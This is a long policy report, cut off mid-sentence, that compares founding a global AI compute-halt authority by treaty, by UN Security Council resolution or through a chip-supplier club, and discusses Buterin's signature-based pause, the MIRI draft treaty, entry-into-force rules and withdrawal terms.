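# Founding a global AI halt authority by treaty, Security Council resolution or supplier club

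## What a halt authority would do and why its origin matters

A halt authority is a proposed international body that could order a large share of the world's AI compute shut down or slowed. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Supporters of a halt authority fear that some developer will build an AI system that nobody can control, and that governments will then need a way to stop the work everywhere at once, including in countries that would rather continue.

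Engineers know a good deal about how to find AI chips and switch them off, but it is much less clear what would give an international body the right to order a shutdown. States could negotiate and ratify a treaty, the UN Security Council could pass a binding resolution, or the few states that make AI chips and chip-making machines could agree among themselves. The choice matters because states that regard an order as void would keep their chips running, and their developers would gain on everyone who obeyed.

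Whether anyone should halt AI development at all is a separate dispute. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) defines "capability restraint" as the ability to hold development back when safety requires it, and counts it among three factors that safe development needs, along with progress in safety and good evaluation of risk. Carlsmith works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes for himself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) replies that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is nowhere near that long, so Lifland thinks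 such a slowdown probably requires an international deal. The disagreement over feasibility bears on founding, the act that creates a halt authority and gives it its powers, because a halt is feasible only if somebody can acquire the standing to order it.

### Why compute is the lever

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and governments can control compute far more easily than the other three. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons. Compute is detectable, because large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier or a government can keep a physical chip away from a user, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a trained model can pass it on. It is quantifiable, so an order can specify a percentage and an inspector can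 check it. Finally, a few firms dominate several key steps in making the chips.

Detectability matters most once an order is in force. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A, a proposed US-China agreement, puts about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute in large, declarable data centres. If that figure is right, an authority that can reach only the large sites would still cover nearly all of that compute. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. They could verify some with existing hardware, but others would first need major investment. Mechanisms built into chips could also help with enforcement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers chips that report their own location and offline licensing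 schemes for AI chips.

### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, sketched how an international halt might work. Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, uses "d/acc" to mean speeding up defensive technologies that spread power instead of concentrating it. Critics from the AI safety community had objected that this programme needs decades, while superintelligent AI might be about six years away. He considered two strategies in response, the milder of which is to make people legally liable for damage that AI does. If he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would favour a capacity to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical period. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a century of complacent work.

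Buterin's more advanced version builds the halt into the hardware. Manufacturers would fit each industrial AI chip, but not consumer hardware, with a trusted security module. Each week, three international bodies would each publish a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. The chip would run for another week only if the module found all three signatures. The signatures would not be tied to any particular device, so a set that kept one chip running would keep them all running. Buterin adds that the module could require a zero-knowledge proof (a proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true) that the bodies had published their signatures on a blockchain. That would make it hard to give a signature privately to a favoured user.

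He wants this all-or-nothing property because he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules. A legal shutdown order can gain exemptions one at a time, while a signature that works for every chip or for none leaves much less room for them.

Requiring all three signatures also heavily favours stopping. Any one body can halt the world's industrial AI by failing to sign, whether deliberately or by accident, and restarting it takes all three. If each body independently missed one weekly signature in a thousand, the chips would have about a 14 per cent chance of stopping at some point in a given year. Buterin expects that the mere ability to halt AI would do developers little harm, which seems right only if the bodies are very reliable.

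Chips already in data centres have no such module. Suppose that the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year and that every new chip carries the module from a certain date. After three years, the older chips would still make up an eighth of the stock, and it would take some months more for them to fall below a tenth. Until then, withholding signatures could not cut compute by 90 per cent. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points to a quicker fix, a firmware switch that uses the security hardware in existing chips, but concedes that sophisticated physical attacks on a single weak point could defeat it. The paper instead proposes building thousands of small security blocks throughout future generations of chips, each of which would check for up-to-date authorisation and block essential operations without it. This design would be much harder to tamper with, but it would again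 mean waiting for new chips to replace the old ones.

Limiting compute may also become less effective over time. Buterin argues against laws that apply only above a set training cost, noting that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for only 6 million dollars and that costs are moving from training models to running them. A cut in total compute works better because it covers both training and running, and he argues that the quality of AI depends heavily on compute, especially in the early versions of a new approach. But he grants that the pause button is a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

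One critic called the plan naive because nobody would enforce such a cut by military means. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but thought it less difficult than other pauses, because the hardware enforces the cut and people make the critical decisions before the dangerous period begins. This reasonably answers the objection about enforcement, but it means the hardest political work comes years early, when the danger is still a forecast and governments have the least reason to give anything up.

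Buterin returned to the idea on 17 December 2025, after the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres. Basu reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI Data Centres* that he would rather build a "pause button" that could cut compute by 90 to 99 per cent than slow development immediately. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) reported that he also wanted policy to treat very large clusters differently from smaller hardware. By November 2026 he had come to support slowing the data-centre race itself, as Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check*.

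### The bodies that sign

The signature scheme needs three bodies with the authority to sign or refuse. Buterin describes them only as "major international bodies", at least one of them without military ties. They might be existing organisations or new ones. Somebody would have to appoint the officials who hold the keys, set the grounds on which they may refuse, and replace a body that had gone wrong, but Buterin does not settle who. Chip makers would need to know whose signatures count, because a module can check a signature only if it holds some record of the valid signers. The chip would accept a signature from anyone who had the keys, whether or not they had the right to use them.

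Buterin also dislikes export controls, because they rely on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other, and he would rather limit everyone "on an equal footing". *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) attacks the small-coalition thinking behind a plan in which safety-minded AI companies race ahead, pause among themselves near the point of danger, and release their system just before less careful rivals catch up. Both objections count against a halt authority that a handful of chip-making states set up for the rest of the world, although the second concerns companies, not governments. He also warned in 2025 that the centre of a centralised scheme is often the source of risk. Requiring three signatories instead of one partly addresses that worry, provided that the same governments do not control all three.

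Some planners would do without a central body. Under Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, each government would regulate the AI companies on its own territory, and all the parties could check on one another. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a similar call in July for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, as part of a deal among all major world powers. National regulation avoids giving a new institution a great deal of power, but a halt would then require several governments to give the same order at the same time and keep it in force while watching one another for cheating. A halt authority would make that decision once for all of them, which is its main attraction and also the reason its origin is so contentious.

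### Legality and legitimacy

An authority's origin can be flawed in two ways. The first concerns legality, or whether the authority's powers are valid under existing law. For example, a treaty on nuclear inspections legally obliges only the states that have joined it to admit inspectors.

"Legitimacy" has two senses, both concerning the right to rule. In the normative sense, a body is legitimate if it has that right. South Africa's apartheid parliament lawfully enacted the pass laws, which controlled where Black South Africans could live and travel, but it had no right to rule a majority that could not vote for it. In the sociological sense, a body is legitimate if people widely believe it has the right to rule. Many Europeans once obeyed their kings because they believed God had appointed them, and that belief made the kings legitimate in this sense whether or not it was true.

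A halt authority could be legal without being legitimate in either sense, or legitimate without being legal. Its orders might be legally valid even though the countries that lose most from them had no say in its design. A frightening accident might persuade most governments that it deserved obedience, but that belief might fade after six months, with half the order still to run. Ministries and courts will look to legality when they decide whether they may force a data-centre operator to comply. Whether the public will tolerate the losses for a whole year depends more on sociological legitimacy. Normative legitimacy concerns whether governments ought to obey, which a strong sense of danger does not settle by itself.

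### Three foundings and one order

States could found the authority by negotiating a treaty, which each would then ratify under its own constitution. The text could name the signing bodies and their powers in as much detail as the parties can agree on. The Security Council could instead act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures against threats to the peace, provided none of its five permanent members casts a veto. A third option is a supplier club, a group of states that make a sensitive technology and agree on whom to sell it to. The states that make AI chips and chip-making machines could refuse to sell any industrial AI chip without a security module and choose the bodies whose signatures the module accepts.

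This report compares the three founding routes using one example order, a 90 per cent cut in the world's industrial AI compute for 12 months. Both figures are at the mild end of Buterin's range. If the cut were spread evenly, an operator of 200,000 AI chips could keep 20,000 running, for training and serving customers combined. Phones and laptops would not be affected.

The signature scheme is not well suited to this order, because a missing signature stops every chip that has the module. To keep a tenth of industrial compute running, the founders could leave a tenth of it without modules, but somebody would have to choose whose. Or the bodies could sign in about five weeks of the year and refuse in the other 47, which would cut the hours of computing by the right amount but let every developer run at full power during those five weeks. Otherwise the authority would have to allocate the remaining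 tenth by ordinary legal orders, with the risk of exemptions that Buterin wanted to avoid.

Five questions apply to each founding:

- Who agreed to it? State consent, a state's own agreement to take on an obligation, is the usual source of obligations in international law.
- Whom does it bind? It might bind the states that joined, or all states, or in practice anyone who needs to buy chips. Most large data centres belong to companies, which an international body can normally reach only through the governments of the countries where they operate.
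- How fast can it act? The founding itself may take weeks or decades. Once an authority exists, what counts is the time between a warning and the moment the chips stop, which under weekly signatures could be seven days or less.
- Who can block an order? A member might vote it down or veto it, a national court might suspend it, and a state with enough chips of its own might ignore it.
- Who can end it? Somebody must be able to lift the order early if the danger passes, and somebody must decide whether it can continue after the twelfth month. The same question arises for the authority itself. If members can leave at short notice, it may not outlast its first unpopular order, and if nobody can dissolve it, states have good reason never to create it.

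## Founding by negotiated treaty

International bodies that can give states instructions usually get that power from a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons both began with founding texts that governments negotiated and then accepted one by one. A halt authority founded this way would have a firm legal basis, since every state bound by its orders would have agreed to obey them. But each state would decide whether and when to agree.

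### From a text to a body with powers

Governments first negotiate the treaty's text and adopt it at a conference or in the UN General Assembly. A treaty can still be adopted if one government refuses. In August 1996, India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the disarmament conference in Geneva, which decides by consensus. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

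Governments then sign, which mostly signals that they intend to join. Under the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a country that has signed but not ratified a treaty must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but does not have to carry it out. A country that had only signed a halt treaty could keep its data centres running.

A state takes on the treaty's obligations when it ratifies. In the United States, ratification needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can always block it. The Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. American presidents often avoid this vote by making agreements that Congress approves by ordinary majorities, or that rest on the president's own authority. These agreements are quicker to make, but a later president can often undo them just as quickly.

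The treaty binds the states that ratified it only once it enters into force, under conditions set out in its text. Even then, many governments must pass a law before they can compel private companies to comply. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress took another 18 months to pass the act that applied it to American firms.

Finally, negotiators cannot know when a halt will become necessary, so they would have to let the new body decide that later. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, offers a model. Its parties can tighten the timetable for a chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the new timetable also binds the outvoted states. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The founders of a halt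 authority could divide decisions the same way, by writing the 90 per cent cut into the treaty and letting the authority choose the date.

National courts may still refuse to enforce decisions made by a treaty body. The parties to the Montreal Protocol decided how much methyl bromide, a pesticide, the United States could keep producing, and an environmental group asked an American court to enforce the limit. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) the federal appeals court in Washington refused, calling the decision a political commitment rather than law it could apply. A data-centre company could use the same argument against a shutdown order unless Congress had already given the authority's orders legal force by statute.

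### States that stay out

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that is not a party unless that state consents. Article 35 requires consent to obligations to be in writing. There is a partial exception for a treaty rule that becomes custom, a practice that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it, but a new rule about AI chips would have no such practice behind it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it never obliged them to give up nuclear weapons.

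States outside the treaty are a practical problem for the example order as well as a legal one. Suppose they host 5 per cent of the world's industrial AI compute and keep it all running. To cut the world total by 90 per cent, the parties would have to reduce their compute from 95 per cent of the original total to 5 per cent, leaving them with only as much as the outsiders. If outsiders kept more than 10 per cent running, the parties could not carry out the order even by switching off every chip they had.

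Any state with more than a tenth of the world's compute can defeat a halt order by staying out of the treaty, however the treaty is worded. A smaller state cannot do this alone, but it gains more from staying out as more states join.

### Entry into force and the vetoes it creates

Treaties differ a good deal in what has to happen before they bind anyone.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Opened for signature | In force |
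|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 other states | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 180 days after the 65th ratification, and at least two years after opening | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| Test-ban treaty | Ratification by all 44 states on a list | September 1996 | Not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 55 ratifications, including industrialised states with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | March 1998 | February 2005 |

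The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed states ratify it, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The negotiators wanted no country capable of building a bomb to remain outside, so they gave each of the 44 the power to block the treaty. If each had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be about one in ten. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine were missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. A preparatory commission has still built a worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests. A halt authority could similarly start counting chips before its treaty was in force, but it could not require anyone to switch them off until then.

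Any 65 states could bring the Chemical Weapons Convention into force by ratifying it, so no single state had a veto. If each of 190 countries had an even chance of ratifying, the 65th ratification would be all but certain. But under this rule a treaty can take effect without the states that matter. When Hungary became the 65th state to ratify in October 1996, neither the United States nor Russia, which had by far the largest stockpiles, had done so. The resulting deadline helped bring in the United States, which ratified four days before the convention took effect, partly because it would otherwise have had no inspectors and no seat on the governing council at the start. Russia followed in November 1997.

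Kyoto's rule weighted states by their emissions, so one large emitter's refusal to ratify could give another a veto. The United States, which accounted for 36 per cent of the relevant emissions, declined to ratify in 2001. The other industrialised states had the remaining 64 per cent, but without Russia's 17 per cent they could not reach the required 55. Russia could therefore demand concessions in return for ratifying. It ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization.

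A halt treaty could use a similar rule and enter into force once its parties hosted, say, 95 per cent of industrial AI compute. That would give a veto to every state with more than 5 per cent. States with more than 10 per cent already have one in practice, because a halt order cannot succeed without them, so a clause naming them would concede little. A list of 44 states would also give vetoes to countries whose data centres hardly affect whether a halt succeeds.

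### How much consent is worth

A state that has ratified a treaty has little ground to call the resulting duties invalid, though it may not have chosen them freely. The Vienna Convention voids a treaty that a state accepted because of an unlawful threat or use of force. At the conference that wrote the convention, a group of developing countries wanted the rule to cover economic and political pressure too, but they had to settle for a separate declaration condemning it. A government that joins a halt treaty because a great power has threatened its trade has therefore joined validly, but consent obtained this way does much less for legitimacy, in either the normative or the sociological sense.

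A treaty can also impose unequal duties from the start. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. All the others had to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no deadline. Nearly every country accepted these terms, but many have long complained about them.

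A treaty can also hold a state to consent that it gave once and cannot easily revisit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of the parties could decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, without a vote. A state that had ratified in 1970 had agreed to that procedure, but a government that disliked the result could only comply or leave. The problem would be worse with a halt authority, because its purpose is to make decisions that nobody can specify when they sign.

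### The MIRI draft

The most detailed text available is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), which sets out fifteen articles with commentary. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. The team calls its numbers guesses and concedes that the political will does not yet exist. The draft proposes a standing limit on AI development, possibly for decades, rather than an emergency halt, but it contains most of the mechanisms that a halt authority would need.

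The draft sets its limits on training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller runs do not. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft measures computing capacity in Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, while a data centre with 100,000 could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. The draft therefore requires every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days of entry into force. Operators may still run existing models there.

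The draft's limits apply equally to all parties, including the United States and China, which makes it fairer on its face than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But its approval rules favor those two countries. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a mid-sized model would need the consent of two foreign governments, while Brazil could not block runs in California or Beijing.

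The agreement's governing body, the Executive Council, initially has two members, the United States and China. It sets policy and the budget, approves short-notice inspections and appoints the Director-General, who heads a technical body. All the Council's proactive decisions need consensus, so either member can block them. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The Council may invite other parties to join a discussion, but they cannot vote. Only Council members fund the regular budget.

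When delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can act alone to immediately lower the training thresholds, reduce the size at which a cluster counts as covered, or widen the range of forbidden research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless both Council members approve it. Each member also has a general veto over the technical body, so one of them could probably end a change sooner. The Director-General could use this power to stop large training runs worldwide for a month, but not to switch off the chips that serve customers. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can also pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, without waiting for the Council. The pause lasts until the body judges that the runs can safely continue. As a last resort, a single party may act alone, by sabotage or military force, against a project if it has credible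 evidence that the project is aimed at superintelligence.

**Powering down.** Elsewhere the draft does apply to chips in ordinary use. If the technical body finds that it cannot verify what some hardware is doing, the operator must power it off, again without a prior decision by the Council. The approved verification methods may include switches that let the Council disable chips remotely, and the technical body may also limit how fast chips run. But each of these powers exists to enforce the training rules, and using them to cut all computing by 90 per cent would go well beyond that purpose.

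**Entry into force.** The draft refers to the date on which it enters into force but has no article on signature, ratification or how that date is set. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a treaty takes effect once all the states that negotiated it have agreed to be bound. If the United States and China negotiated alone, the treaty would take effect once both had ratified it. If they invited 50 governments to help write the text, each of the 50 could prevent it from taking effect. A real treaty would need an explicit clause. Judging by the draft's aims, that clause would probably require ratification by the two Council members and let other states join later.

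**Amendment and withdrawal.** The Council must send proposed amendments to all parties with an explanation, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's two members agree. Unless a treaty says otherwise, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. A party that objects can withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula the drafters took from arms-control treaties. During those 12 months it must transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines to a place the Council approves, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

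#### Whose consent it rests on

Every party consents when it joins, but after that the agreement depends on the consent of two governments, which can rewrite any article for all the others. A dissatisfied party could leave only by giving up the hardware the treaty covers. Lawyers would still call the treaty valid because each state accepted those terms, but ratifying it would be closer to permanently transferring authority than to accepting a list of duties.

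Scher and colleagues defend the narrow Council mainly by arguing that decision-making should reflect where power over AI lies. The United States and China lead the field, and no agreement can work without them. They add that the rules can follow the technology faster when fewer parties have to agree to a change, and that a consensus rule makes it hard to loosen the restrictions under short-term pressure. They say they take no position on the Council's final membership and leave it to negotiation. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 is blunter, and describes a bilateral agreement that other countries join later, with a Council "initially and perhaps ultimately" of two.

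The power of the United States and China is a good reason to give them vetoes, because a council that outvoted them could not enforce its orders. It is a weaker reason to exclude other countries from the council, since a larger council could let them vote and still keep both vetoes. Speed is a better argument for a council of two, but it applies mainly in emergencies. Routine matters such as the budget could wait for a wider vote.

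*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is another version of the text, with nearly the same technical rules but a governing structure that relies more on the parties' consent. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten members elected for two-year terms. Most decisions need a simple majority, and no member has a veto. All parties meet at least once a year in a conference where each has one vote. Every party must accept an amendment, except that one recommended by the council passes if no party rejects it within 90 days.

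Under the MIRI draft of November 2025, two willing governments could add a power to halt all computing in a matter of hours. Under the book's version, adding it would take three months, and any one of perhaps 190 states could block it. But if the founders had included the power from the start, eight votes out of 15 would be enough to use it, even if the United States and China objected. It is hard to imagine either country ratifying such a treaty.

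### A compute cap that anyone could start

Andrea Miotti, a campaigner on AI safety, and a co-author had already drafted a shorter treaty in 2023. It sets a "moratorium threshold", again at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a "danger threshold" at 10²¹, above which developers must show that they follow safety rules. It is much stricter than the MIRI draft in requiring the parties to prohibit the possession and use of systems above the moratorium threshold, as well as their development. The parties would therefore have to withdraw most of today's leading models.

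Its institutions are much weaker. It commits the parties only to negotiate in good faith to create an agency, which would eventually adjust the thresholds and could lift the moratorium if it found a way to build advanced AI safely. Until then, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold. Each country would also have to prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a dangerous training run or withdrawing a dangerous model. National governments would order and carry out any halt themselves, each on its own territory.

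The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. Any two states could start it, even two with no AI industry, so no single state could block it, but it might have little effect. Early entry into force might still be useful if it gave larger countries something to join, as it did with chemical weapons. But the Chemical Weapons Convention gave latecomers a reason to hurry by offering seats and inspectors in a working organisation. The compute-cap treaty could not offer these until its agency existed. Miotti's later *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) makes a simpler and more urgent demand, that governments ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning.

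### Getting out

A state will consider how it could leave a treaty before it joins. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how comparable treaties end and found none that specified when the whole treaty should lapse because it had achieved its goal. These treaties mostly regulate withdrawal by a single dissatisfied state. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows a party to leave only if all parties agree, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

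Treaties with exit clauses have a mixed record. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many parties still refuse to recognise that it has left. But no other state has tried to leave that treaty, so an exit clause need not lead to many withdrawals.

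For a cap on AI training, Finke recommends a term of five years. A new organisation would spend that time proposing conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier, in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest-built leading data centre took about four months, so the parties would be free to respond by the time the outsider finished. Without such an outsider, Finke would include no withdrawal clause.

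Applied to the example order, these notice periods have very different effects.

| Draft | Notice to leave | Part of a 12-month halt that a state escapes by giving notice on day one |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months, with surrender of chips | None |
| Compute-cap treaty | 6 months | The last 6 months |
| Finke | 4 months | The last 8 months |

Four months' notice of withdrawal is reasonable for a cap that lasts years, but too short for a one-year halt. Each party would know that any other could be back at full capacity by the fifth month, and so would have reason to give notice itself as a precaution. The founders could prevent this by suspending the right to withdraw while a halt order is in force. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons similarly keeps a departing state bound for as long as it is in an armed conflict. Governments might be more reluctant to ratify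 a treaty with such a clause, though.

A treaty's duration also determines who benefits from deadlock. Under Finke's plan, the agreement ends if the parties cannot agree to continue it, so those who want to resume AI development only have to wait. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration and can be loosened only if both Council members agree, so either member can keep the limits in place by refusing.

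### Where governments stand

No government has begun formal negotiations on anything like these drafts, though the United States and China have taken some small steps. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) covered a further agreement, on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Such channels resemble the confidence-building that the MIRI drafters would start with. In late November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*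 (Udinmwen, 2026).

The UN has bodies for discussing AI, but none that can order anyone to stop. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two that the General Assembly set up in August 2025, a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue to build agreement among countries. In September 2026, leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but asked for practical solutions. The same month, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the AI companies' own warnings make work on international law urgent. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI.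 Such a law could one day implement a treaty, but by itself it binds only one country.

Britain has made the most concrete diplomatic proposal. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote during its presidency in 2027 of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

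- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

None of the guardrails limits compute, and none gives an international body the power to order anything. The commitment to "step in" comes closest, but it leaves open who would do so and on whose authority. The G20 is also a poor place to create legal duties, since its members normally issue joint declarations, which are political promises. Its advantage is that both the United States and China are members. Incident reports and independent checks would give a future halt authority evidence for deciding when to act.

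Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), although Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Even if they all sign on time, any treaty that grew out of the compact would come after that.

### The example order under a treaty

If a serious warning arrived before a treaty existed, states would still have to negotiate one. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years of intermittent talks to agree on START, their 1991 treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons. Fear might shorten talks on an AI treaty to weeks, but states would still have to ratify it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months to go from opening for signature to entry into force, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took 51.

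Delays like these can defeat an order to cut compute by a set percentage. If the world's AI compute doubled every year, it would grow about nineteenfold in 51 months. A 90 per cent cut at that point would leave nearly twice as much compute running as on the day the treaty opened for signature. After 20 months the same cut would leave about a third of the original amount. The drafters could avoid this by measuring the cut from a fixed date, but the longer ratification took, the more an operator would have to switch off. An agreement between the United States and China, resting on the American president's own authority, could take effect in days but would bind only those two countries.

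If an agreement like the MIRI draft were already in force, with nearly every country a party, the Director-General could lower the training thresholds on the first day and stop the largest runs for up to 30 days. Cutting all computing would go beyond the agreement's text, so the Council would have to amend the agreement first. If both members agreed, the amendment would take effect at once and the Council could issue the order the same day. If either refused, existing chips would keep serving customers. The lowered thresholds would lapse within a month, and the government that refused could also veto any longer pause in training.

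National governments would then have to carry out the order. In the United States, data-centre companies could challenge it in court, where *NRDC v. EPA* would help them if Congress had not legislated in advance, and they might also claim compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could gather chips into monitored sites under its constitutional power to take private property, which requires it to pay the owners. Compensating companies for the loss of nine-tenths of the industry's computing power for a year would cost far more.

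In this scenario, France or India would have joined an agreement that limited training, and would now have to turn off most of the chips that run existing services without having had a vote. Each could give notice of withdrawal, but the notice period would last 12 months, as long as the halt itself, and at the end the country would have to give up its chips. Both governments would probably comply at first if the warning frightened them too. If it did not, they would face a lawful order that they had little reason to think fair.

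A treaty written for this purpose could remove several of these difficulties. It could specify the 90 per cent cut and the date from which to measure it, share out the remaining tenth, require each party to pass the necessary laws before joining, and block withdrawal during a halt. Parties other than the United States and China could vote on everything except the emergency decision. Those two countries would still have vetoes because of the number of chips each controls.

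The order would expire after 12 months unless the Council renewed it, which would again require both members to agree. Either government could therefore end the halt by refusing to renew it, even if the danger had not passed. Both would also have to agree to lift the order early, so either one could keep the worldwide halt in force for the full 12 months.

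## Founding by Security Council resolution under Chapter VII

A Security Council resolution can bind states that would refuse to join a treaty. Almost every state belongs to the United Nations, and its 193 members agreed on joining to carry out the Council's decisions, including future ones. The Council could therefore found a halt authority in one afternoon and bind India and Brazil to its orders without asking either of them. But any of the five permanent members can veto the resolution, and they include the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI.

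### From a warning to a binding order

Under Article 39, the first article of Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Once it finds one, it can impose measures instead of only recommending them.

Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. These "may include" the complete or partial interruption of economic relations and of "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The list is not exhaustive, so it does not rule out measures against data centres, which the drafters in 1945 did not foresee. If Article 41 measures prove inadequate, Article 42 lets the Council use force.

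Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. States must therefore do what the Council "decides" they shall do, but "urges" and "calls upon" usually create no duty. A resolution that urged governments to cut their compute would be no more binding than a G20 declaration.

Article 103 gives duties under the Charter priority over duties under any other international agreement. For example, an investment treaty might protect a Dutch company's data centre in Malaysia. If Malaysia switched off the chips on the Council's orders and the company demanded compensation, Malaysia could argue that the order overrode the treaty. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) provisionally accepted a similar argument in 1992. Libya had relied on an aviation treaty to avoid handing over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, but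 the Court held that a Council resolution requiring their surrender appeared to take priority.

Governments could not object that their data centres were a domestic matter. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

### Counting the votes

The Council has 15 members. Five are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A Chapter VII resolution needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. The Council has long accepted that a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution, and the ICJ endorsed that practice in 1971, although the Charter's text seems to require all five to vote in favour.

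Here are two possible votes on a resolution to found a halt authority:
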